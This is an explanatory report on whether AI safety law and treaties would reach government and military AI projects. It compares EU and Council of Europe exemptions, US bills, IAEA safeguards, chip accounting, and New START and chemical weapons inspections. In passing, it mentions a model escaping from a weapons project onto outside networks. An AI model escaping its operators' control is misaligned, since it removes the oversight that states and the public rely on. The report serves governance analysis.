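The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention's text is stricter with governments than with companies. Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private bodies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, a party may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the EU attached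 a declaration on private actors when it ratified.

Article 3 also contains three exclusions, each with different wording:

- National security: a party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that they respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.
- Research: the convention does not apply to systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
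- Defence: matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether.

The open science model is covered once the ministry releases it, but only to the extent that it could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would arguably be covered because it could threaten the right to life. The classified model is not covered because it is a defence matter. The party could choose to exempt an intelligence agency's model, but would still be expected to respect human rights law.

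It is less clear whether the convention covers the dual-use model than whether the AI Act does. The convention's exemption uses the phrase "related to", a looser test than the AI Act's "exclusively", so a government could try to exempt the whole model. However, the convention's explanatory report keeps dual-use systems in scope insofar as their purposes are unrelated to national security. A government that disagreed would not face an inspector, because the convention relies on domestic oversight bodies and on reports that parties send to one another.

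The Council of Europe's AI convention is also not yet in force. The Council of Europe counted 21 signatories in mid-2026, including every G7 member, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database does not list China as a signatory. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

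### California and the bills in Congress

American frontier AI laws contain less about defence, mainly because legislators wrote them with companies in mind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "person" who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act use revenue only to identify "large" developers. In California the threshold is $500 million a year, and developers above it have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A ministry doesn't have revenue in the ordinary sense. SB 53 also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

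Even a broader California law could not regulate the federal government directly. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), a case about workers at the Hanford nuclear site, the US Supreme Court restated that states may not regulate the federal government or discriminate against it or its contractors without Congress's clear consent. A neutral law can sometimes apply to a contractor, so SB 53 might cover the company that runs Lawrence Livermore in California if that company ever trained a large enough model, though the federal government would certainly contest this.

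Congress could regulate federal laboratories, but the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how a bill can leave them out without an express exemption. It covers any "entity" in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a model above 10^26 operations, which could be read to include an agency. But the duty to publish and follow a safety framework applies only to developers with at least $50 million in gross revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Assessment by a licensed outside body is required only at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A laboratory funded by congressional appropriations would probably fall below both revenue thresholds, however much it spent.

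The bill might cover a contractor paid to run the laboratory, but the same exemption as in California would apply. The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, summarises that exemption as "lawful federal activity". Read broadly, it would mean the contractor's safety framework need not include the risk of a model escaping from a lawful weapons project.

The bill went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists it as one of three serious federal proposals in early December, none of which had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This requirement would not affect the classified model, because the laboratory has no plan to release it.

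The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, comes closer to addressing the problem because government evaluators would test models before internal use as well. But its sponsors present it as a law for industry. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes evaluators and duties for "frontier labs" and companies, and quotes Jacobs as saying, "No industry gets to police itself."

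Americans who want limits on their government's own AI tend to seek them through the annual defence authorisation act. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, for example, calls for safeguards in that act. Such rules could bind the Pentagon, but they would give foreigners no right to check compliance.

### Aircraft, warships and reactors

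Governments faced the same question with earlier dangerous technologies, and they answered it in several ways.

| Treaty | State activity left out | Duty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944), Article 3 | Aircraft used in military, customs and police services | States must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their own, and need permission to fly them over another country |
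| Law of the Sea Convention (1982), Article 236 | Warships and other state ships on non-commercial service, but only from the rules on the marine environment | States must ensure that these ships act consistently with the rules "so far as is reasonable and practicable", without impairing operations |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994), Article 2 | Every reactor except land-based civil power plants | None |
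| Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste (1997), Article 3 | Material in military or defence programmes | None, unless the state declares the material or moves it permanently into a purely civilian programme |

State ownership alone does not take a power station out of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Russia's state company has to meet the same standards as a private American utility, and other governments review both countries' safety reports. That is a useful precedent for the open science model. (Nuclear safeguards, which look for diversion to weapons and not for accidents, have a military gap of their own.)

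Full exclusion is simpler for a military because it then has no obligations to other countries under the treaty. The Law of the Sea formula exempts warships from the detailed rules and their enforcement, but still legally requires the state to match those rules where it can. The Chicago Convention's "due regard" requirement is weaker because it protects civil aircraft from military ones but does not require an air force to maintain its own planes to any standard.

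The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl, goes further than all of these. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including those on submarines. A state must notify other states of an accident if the radiation could cross a border and affect their safety. Governments that would never let foreigners inspect their naval reactors still agreed to warn other countries of such accidents.

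### The warship formula applied to AI

Suppose an AI safety treaty required companies to test models for dangerous abilities before using them, protect the weights, report serious incidents and admit outside auditors. A clause for state projects, modelled on Article 236, might read:

*These rules do not apply to AI that a state develops or runs for its armed forces or intelligence services. Each state must nevertheless make sure, by measures that do not impair that work, that these projects follow the rules so far as is reasonable and practicable.*

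Testing before use is clearly practicable for the weapons laboratory, because the state can employ reviewers who have security clearance and do not answer to the project's director. The laboratory wants to protect the weights anyway. It could also keep a tested way of shutting the model down and record its reasons whenever it departed from a rule. Reporting incidents is partly practicable, because the laboratory could warn other countries that a model had got onto outside networks without describing what the model was for. It would almost certainly call foreign auditors impracticable.

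The clause would require a good deal of safety work but very little proof that it had been done. The state would decide for itself what was practicable, and its evidence would be secret. Other governments could protest, but they could not demand the test results, enter the laboratory or stop a training run. Going to court might not help either. The Law of the Sea Convention lets states opt out of its compulsory dispute procedures for military activities, as China and Russia have done, and states would probably want the same option for AI.

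A treaty that exempts the military can still change its behaviour when a domestic institution enforces the treaty's rules. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, exempts warships in nearly the same words as Article 236 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 1987 the US Congress still set the Navy a deadline to comply with MARPOL's ban on dumping plastic at sea. The Navy needed several extra years, but it fitted its surface ships with machines that melt plastic waste into discs for storage on board. Congress could set a similar deadline for a weapons laboratory to comply with AI safety rules. The precedent is weaker for a state whose legislature does not control its military. It is also limited because outsiders can spot plastic in the sea more easily than an untested model.

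### Leaving military AI until later

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-developed argument for starting with civilian AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for how well they regulate AI. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The model comes from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where access to markets already depends on meeting international standards.

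Advocates of civilian-only oversight would exempt AI that a state directly controls and builds for sensitive work, such as military operations or spying. They argue that companies do most frontier development, so the serious risks should appear there first. They also argue that civilian regulation has working precedents and suits states' interests, whereas military arms control would be slow. A civilian system could also test procedures that governments might later apply to their armed forces.

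This definition depends on who builds a model and why, so it classifies some cases differently from the AI Act. It would cover the open science model. It would also cover a model that OpenAI trained for general sale, even after a weapons laboratory bought a copy, but probably not the laboratory's own tuned version. Most Chinese frontier models would be covered too, because private firms build them for ordinary customers. As of December 2026, the proposal would therefore cover every frontier model known to the public, which is a strong practical advantage.

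The objection to a civilian-only agreement is that it gives governments an incentive to move AI development into state-run projects. If a training run is too risky for a certified regulator to approve, a defence ministry could take it over and continue. The country would keep its certificate because the certifying organisation would assess only the country's regulation of civilian AI. Stricter civilian rules would make the incentive to use the exemption stronger.

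Aviation suggests that a military exemption need not lead governments to reclassify civilian projects on a large scale. Governments have not turned airlines into air forces to escape safety rules, and one reason is that state aircraft need special permission to enter another country's airspace. An exempt AI model could face a similar restriction if treaty members refused to buy it or anything made with it. This would deter a company that depends on foreign customers, but not a weapons laboratory, which has no customers to lose. A government would also have the most reason to hide a training run that a regulator had refused.

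A first agreement could narrow the loophole without covering military AI in full. It could borrow the Joint Convention's rule on transfers, so that a military model had to meet civilian standards before it was released or sold. It could also require states to report when they moved a civilian model or a large block of computing power into an exempt programme, which the Joint Convention does not do for transfers in that direction. The duty to warn of accidents could apply to every AI project, as the equivalent nuclear duty applies to every reactor. Governments might accept these terms more readily than inspections, since none of them involves showing model weights to foreigners. The transfer reports would be the hardest to trust, because a government that moved work to hide it would have a strong reason not to report the move.

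## IAEA safeguards and how far they carry over to AI

Outside inspectors could check a government's reports about its computing power, much as they already check reports about nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, uses accounting, inspections and analysis, together called safeguards, to establish that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA (2025) counted more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. According to IAEA figures, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force by June 2025.

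IAEA safeguards are a promising model for state AI projects because governments are the parties to safeguards agreements. A state-run reactor is subject to the same inspections as a private one. But the five countries the system recognises as nuclear powers accept much less inspection than everyone else, and the two leaders in frontier AI, the United States and China, are among the five.

### From agreement to annual conclusion

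The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for these agreements, covers uranium, plutonium and thorium in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, on its own territory or "under its control anywhere". An AI agreement with the same wording would cover a computing hall that a government ran abroad under a data embassy agreement.

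After signing, the state declares its nuclear material in a first report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state also describes the design of each facility. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for this description as soon as a government decides to build; the earlier deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Each facility has one or more "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The state reports changes in each zone's stock monthly.

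The template also protects secrets. A government can ask inspectors to read sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending copies to IAEA headquarters. It can also ask for a separate balance area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors concentrate on what enters and leaves. An AI agreement could draw the same kind of boundary around a secret computing hall and have inspectors count the chips going in and out.

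Inspectors first verify the opening report. On later routine visits they compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count and measure material, take samples, and check seals and cameras. Under the IAEA template, they give 24 hours' notice for plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for most other places. They can also make some visits unannounced, at random. Routine inspectors may go only to agreed points in a facility, and the template limits their time to about 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. The state can reject individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the rest. If the IAEA thinks it has not learned enough, it can ask for a special inspection. Any additional access requires the state's agreement, and a dispute goes to the agency's governing board.

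Analysts then compare three streams of information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists them as the state's own reports, the agency's findings in the field, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. A false entry in one stream may contradict something in another, so a cheating state has to keep its account consistent across several sources.

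The IAEA publishes its conclusions once a year, and they vary with the type of agreement a state has. In 2024 it could conclude only that the material declared by 31 states remained in peaceful use. States that have also accepted an Additional Protocol can earn the "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use, with no sign of a hidden stock. According to a European Union statement to the agency's board, 75 states had earned this conclusion and another 63 were still being evaluated. The IAEA offers credible assurance rather than certainty. It also has no power to punish a state that does not comply, as Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*

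### Accounting for nuclear material

At the end of each accounting period, usually about a year, the operator measures the stock in each balance area and works out whether anything is missing:

opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock = material unaccounted for

How to interpret the result depends on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies are separate objects that an inspector can count, so the result should be zero, and any other number should be investigated. Powders, liquids and gases stick to pipes and are hard to measure exactly, so the result is rarely zero even when no material has been diverted. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakes, the uncertainty would be 8 kg, which is enough for a bomb.

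The agency calls that amount a significant quantity, defined as roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded. It also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. These conversion times underlie the IAEA's traditional detection goals:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Traditional detection goal |
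|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal, or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds, such as oxides | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

So even if the agency met its deadline for detecting a theft, a state could already have made the stolen metal into parts for a bomb. Safeguards rely partly on deterrence, because a government that expects to be caught within weeks may decide against trying. An AI agreement would likewise need to specify both how much computing power matters and how quickly inspectors must notice that it is missing.

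### What the Additional Protocol added

The original agreements concentrated on declared material. The IAEA sought wider powers after learning that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite having a safeguards agreement. In 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, providing for those powers. States choose whether to accept the protocol, but it binds them once it is in force. By mid-2025 it was in force in 144 states.

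A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare its uranium mines, nuclear waste, fuel-cycle research, and manufacture and export of specialised equipment, as well as its nuclear material. The first declaration is due within 180 days, followed by an update every May and export reports every quarter, according to NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020). For AI, the natural counterparts would be chip factories, chip exports and large data centres under construction. Research would be harder to cover. The nuclear protocol excludes basic science, but in AI basic science can produce more efficient training methods, which let developers do more with the same number of chips.

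The protocol also lets inspectors visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, either to check that none is there or to resolve an inconsistency in its reports. They usually give 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site for another purpose, they can ask to see any building on it with two hours' notice, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that the agency may give even less notice in exceptional circumstances. The state can request managed access, which lets it shield sensitive items while inspectors answer the question they came to resolve.

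Short-notice inspections work well for nuclear material because particles of uranium and plutonium cling to surfaces, and inspectors can swab those surfaces for samples. A government that empties a building in two hours will probably leave traces. At an AI site, two hours would be too short to remove several thousand installed chips unnoticed, but long enough to stop a training run, move the weights and delete the logs. Short-notice inspections of AI sites would therefore be better at finding undeclared hardware than at determining how it had been used.

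### Voluntary offers from the nuclear powers

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. According to the US State Department, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this during the 1967 negotiations. They feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage if American and British firms were not inspected too. The nuclear powers responded with "voluntary offer agreements", under which each gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. The American agreement took effect in 1980.

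Under a voluntary offer, inspectors check only that material at the selected facilities stays under safeguards unless the state withdraws it in the permitted way. They do not check whether the state is making nuclear weapons, since these countries are known to have them. In its 2024 conclusion for the five, reproduced by Nuclear Engineering International, the agency found that material at the selected facilities had remained in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". All five also have Additional Protocols, but they chose which measures to include. The American one exempts activities of direct national security significance.

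The inequality suited the NPT's purpose, which was to stop more countries from getting the bomb, so inspectors concentrated on countries without one. An AI safety agreement would have a different purpose, because the most capable projects are probably also the most dangerous. If it copied the NPT's division, with full inspection for states without frontier AI and voluntary offers from states with it, inspectors would spend their time in countries like Brazil and Norway. The United States could offer the computers that train Genesis-Science-1, the open science model, and leave Venado off the list. The inspectorate could then truthfully report that everything at the selected sites was in order without learning anything about the classified work that worried other governments.

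Voluntary offers show that nuclear powers will let foreign inspectors into some state facilities when the alternative is losing other countries' support for a treaty. States without frontier AI could use the same pressure. But the concession that non-nuclear states won in the 1960s was about fair treatment of civilian industry, and it did not cover weapons laboratories. Inspecting classified AI projects would require a concession that none of the five nuclear-weapon states made in the NPT negotiations.

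### Submarine fuel

Non-nuclear-weapon states have a military exception too. The NPT forbids them nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines, and navies do not want inspectors near their reactors. Paragraph 14 of the safeguards template lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows. Brazil and Australia, which both plan to operate nuclear-powered submarines, have held talks with the IAEA about using Paragraph 14.

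To exempt nuclear material from safeguards for a military activity, a state has to tell the IAEA about the activity and promise not to use the material for weapons while it is exempt. The state and the agency then agree on the period or circumstances in which the exemption applies. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA can't demand classified knowledge of the military activity, and its agreement to the exemption does not count as approval of the activity.

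This is the closest precedent for requiring a state to report when it moves computing power into an exempt programme. Under a similar clause, a government that transferred 10,000 chips to its defence ministry would report their number, type and expected return date, but not their purpose. Other governments would at least know how much computing power the exemption covered.

Paragraph 14 would give weaker protection for chips than for uranium. When submarine fuel comes back, inspectors can detect a shortage by measuring it and comparing it with what left. But the ministry could train a model on the 10,000 chips, return them all intact, and keep the model. An AI version of paragraph 14 would therefore have to track how long chips spend outside inspection, and perhaps limit that time.

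### Krawec's comparison of 24 inspection tools

Most arguments about copying the IAEA concern the institution as a whole. Krawec, writing in July 2026, instead took 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI counterpart to each, both for the development of models and for the computing hardware. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an equivalent agency. The study applies four feasibility tests:

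- Technical: how complex would the tool be to build?
- Institutional: could one party set it up alone, or would it need international cooperation?
- Political: who would be willing and able to do it?
- Temporal: could it start within about a year?

Krawec discusses three tools in detail and gives the highest overall rating to a public database modelled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System. The agency's software searches the web for nuclear keywords, adds new items twice a day, and tags each with a country, a facility and a predicted relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries for the countries they cover. An AI version could collect model announcements, patents, research papers and shipping records for chips. It rates highly because researchers could start one without permission from any government or company.

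Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Since 1993 states have been able to tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about trade in equipment. As an AI counterpart, Krawec proposes that companies publish more about computing use, incidents and outside audits. Some already publish "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and risks, and Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation could push them to disclose more. That threat would not persuade a defence ministry. A government might still report voluntarily to reassure a rival, but it would choose what to reveal.

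Hardware inventories would be confidential lists of every chip, server and network device in a data centre, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that the IAEA receives. The idea is technically simple, but Krawec gives it a low rating because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists, and no such body exists.

The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool soon, not how much it would reveal about a government that wants to hide something. For state projects, the tools that are easier to introduce are mostly the ones that would reveal less. A public database can capture a lot when governments disclose their projects, and outsiders know that Venado runs OpenAI's models because NNSA announced it. The database would capture much less about a project that nobody announced. A compulsory inventory is the hardest of the three tools to obtain, but it is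 the only one that would oblige a state to declare a number that inspectors could test. The ratings are also one researcher's judgements, and Krawec mostly has companies in mind. Krawec's advice to collect overlapping streams of information seems right for states as well, since an inventory is much easier to test against independent records.

### A chip account

Suppose a state declares 100,000 AI chips at a government data centre. Over the next year it reports receiving 20,000 more and retiring 5,000. Inspectors then count 114,600:

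100,000 + 20,000 − 5,000 − 114,600 = 400 chips unaccounted for

Chips, like fuel assemblies, are separate objects with serial numbers, so none should be unaccounted for. The most likely explanation for the 400 missing chips is poor record-keeping, such as technicians throwing away failed chips without recording it. Inspectors would still have to consider what the chips could be used for if someone had taken them.

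With the assumptions used earlier for Venado, 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, a year's training (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) on the missing chips would amount to:

400 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations

That is about a twentieth of 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53. A state would need about 7,900 such chips to reach the threshold within a year, so 7,900 is a reasonable first guess at a "significant quantity". A loss of 400 is well below that, but if 20 data centres each lost 400 chips, the state would have enough. Inspectors would therefore need to combine the accounts for the whole country, just as the IAEA watches for small diversions that add up.

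The 5,000 retired chips are more worrying than the 400 missing ones. If the state had moved them to another building instead of scrapping them, they could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in a year, more than half the threshold, and inspectors would see nothing wrong in the account. The IAEA's glossary lists overstated removals among the standard ways to hide a diversion. The agency releases discarded nuclear material from safeguards only after determining that nobody can practicably recover or use it. Similarly, AI inspectors would have to see the old chips destroyed.

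A state could also understate what it receives. If it bought 28,000 chips, reported 20,000 and sent the rest to a secret site, the account would still balance. The IAEA catches this kind of fraud by matching one country's exports with another's imports. For chips, the inspectorate could compare the state's figures with the manufacturer's sales records, if the manufacturer was in another country. A state that made its own chips would control both sets of records, so inspectors would also need access to its factories.

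Counting the chips at a declared site is the easy part of verification. Suppose the state had replaced 7,900 of the 115,000 chips with dummies. Inspectors who tested just 43 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. If there were only 400 dummies, inspectors would have to test about 860 chips for the same chance, which is still less than 1% of the stock. The IAEA's template expressly allows such random sampling. The method assumes that inspectors can tell a working chip from a fake and that the state has not borrowed chips from elsewhere for the visit. Checking serial numbers at several sites on the same day would make borrowing harder.

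### Differences between chips and plutonium

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as they are now, but limits on chips and computation would go out of date as the technology improves. If chips become four times as fast, a state will need only about 2,000 of them to reach 10^26 operations in a year. Better training methods would also let it build an equally capable model with fewer operations. An AI agreement would therefore have to count chips by type and let a technical body revise the limits often. Safeguards agreements offer a partial precedent, because the IAEA and the state can change the detailed procedures without amending the agreement. Revising a limit is more contentious, since a lower limit restricts a government that had planned around the old one.

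Model weights cause a more basic problem for material accounts, which can reveal a theft of plutonium because the store then holds less. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so no stocktake could reveal the copy. Copying also makes small losses of chips more serious. The 400 missing chips are too few to train a frontier model from scratch, but a state that already had a copy of one could use them to fine-tune it for weapons work or to run it.

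The greatest difference is that an AI chip looks the same after training a dangerous model as after forecasting the weather. Nuclear inspectors can measure how highly enriched a uranium sample is, and particles in a plant's dust can reveal work that the operator did not declare. In the example, the declared data centre has about 115,000 chips, and if all of them worked on one model they would pass 10^26 operations in about 25 days. The state could therefore train a forbidden model at the declared site between two annual counts without diverting any chips, and its account would still be correct. To detect that, inspectors would need evidence about the workload, such as power readings or the site's own logs, which governments will guard more closely than the number of chips.

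How useful chip accounts would be therefore depends on what states agree to. If they agreed to limit how many chips each could own, inspectors could verify most of the agreement by counting chips, at least at declared sites and factories. If they agreed not to train certain models, or to test models before using them, inspectors could learn from a count only how much computing power each state had available to break the agreement.

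## Arms control and chemical weapons inspections

Governments have sometimes let foreign inspectors into the kind of military site that IAEA safeguards don't cover. American officers have counted the warheads on Russian missiles, and international inspectors have watched armies destroy their nerve gas. Because the hosts had secrets to protect, these inspections resemble an inspection of a classified AI project more closely than civilian reactor inspections do.

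### START I and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. It expired in 2009, and New START replaced it in 2011. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A missile counts as deployed when it is in a launcher that can fire it.

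The official analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) explains that the United States and Russia had to exchange full data on the number, type and location of their weapons within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, and report changes after that. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that reporting a figure for every base makes lies easier to detect. A visit to one Russian base could expose a false figure, whereas the United States would have to know about most Russian bases to disprove a national total.

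Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, usually its serial number. START I had required this only for missiles on mobile launchers, which are the easiest to hide. Inspectors could read the number on a missile and check whether the database listed it at that base. If it was not listed there, the host had broken the treaty, even if its national total was correct.

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were "Type One", at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two", at places that held only non-deployed ones. At the start of a Type One inspection, the host handed over a list of how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Because the host had to commit to the list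 before it knew which missile the inspectors would pick, a false count for any missile could be caught.

START I had allowed 28 inspections a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that New START, despite allowing fewer inspections, gave each site more attention because it covered 35 Russian sites, while START I had covered 70 sites in four countries. Counting each inspection once, the increase is small, from 0.4 to about 0.5 inspections per site each year. The rate reaches 0.8 only if each Type One inspection counts as two, on the grounds that it combined two kinds of START I visit.

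Both treaties relied heavily on national technical means, a state's own satellites and sensors. In New START, the two governments promised not to blind or jam each other's satellites and not to hide weapons from them, with an exception for ordinary shelters and covers at missile bases. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. Under earlier treaties, 30 American monitors lived next to that factory. They watched the perimeter and checked anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile, but they never went inside. A similar system would be harder to run at a chip factory because chips are small enough to carry out in a pocket.

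START I protected secrets even more simply, by assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, usually the most that type had carried in tests, instead of counting the actual warheads. An AI treaty could borrow this rule by treating every declared chip as if it ran at full speed all year. Inspectors would not have to look at workloads, but a ministry that used its chips for weather forecasting would use up as much of its limit as if it had trained a frontier model on them.

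### What ended in February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but inspections had stopped almost six years earlier. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* lists 328 inspections since 2011, and none after 1 April 2020, when the United States and Russia paused them because of the coronavirus. In August 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return. It suspended the treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending notifications, and the United States withheld cooperation in response. The expiry ended the legal limits on both arsenals, the rights to data and inspections, and the treaty's protection for satellites.

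No binding agreement has replaced New START. In September 2025, Russian President Vladimir Putin offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year, without inspections. The United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia's foreign minister said in February 2026 that Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did. President Trump wants a new treaty, and his officials want it to address China's growing arsenal too, but China declined to join disarmament talks "at this stage".

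In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the statement gave no timetable. Even if the politics improved, the United States would have fewer people to carry out a successor treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points to funding cuts at the State Department, the US intelligence director's office and the nonproliferation office of NNSA, the agency that runs Venado.

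The collapse of New START inspections weakens the treaty as a precedent for AI, but the inspections had worked for nine years between governments that distrusted each other. They stopped because of a pandemic and then a war, and the treaty had no independent inspectorate that could have carried on without the two governments.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Convention bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. It has no military exemption of the kind found in AI laws, so an army depot or a state weapons laboratory is as open to inspection as a private factory.

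A new member of the OPCW has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons, the sites where they were made and its plans for destroying them. It must secure the weapons and may move them out of storage only to destroy them. Inspectors check the declaration and then watch the destruction. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in July 2023.

Members also declare factories that handle certain chemicals with peaceful uses, because some of these chemicals can also be used in weapons. According to UK government guidance to industry (2016), Britain submits detailed declarations every year, and most of the declared plants are eligible for inspection. These routine visits check whether a declaration is accurate. Between 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries. It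 visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

Routine inspectors go only where a government has said there is something to see. For everything else the Convention provides challenge inspections. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another member's territory or under its control, declared or not. The timetable runs from the moment the inspectors reach the country:

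| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host which site the inspectors will visit |
| By 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| By 36 hours after arrival | The host brings the inspectors to the edge of the site |
| By 108 hours after arrival | The host lets the inspectors inside |
| Up to 84 hours from then | The inspectors do their work, and need the host's agreement to stay longer |
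| 30 days after the inspection | The inspectors deliver their final report |

The host state has no right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to refuse a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but it has only 12 hours to decide. Blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The default therefore favours inspection much more than at the IAEA, where a special inspection needs the state's agreement or a ruling by the board.

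Under the managed access rules, the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see inside the site. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to the presence or absence of banned substances. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

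A country's promise to admit inspectors is only as reliable as the domestic law that implements it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no national security exception, but the American law that implements it lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. If the president did so, the guards at an American weapons laboratory would follow that order despite the Convention.

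### Why no state has asked for a challenge inspection

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's 29 years. The OPCW completed a trial run in the United States in August 2001, so the procedure can work when the host cooperates. For years the United States accused Iran of breaking the Convention but never requested an inspection there.

On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack hit the Syrian town of Douma, and a week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Inspectors could have examined the suspected sites and given other governments evidence that did not require trust in American intelligence, though Syria might have refused to admit the inspectors.

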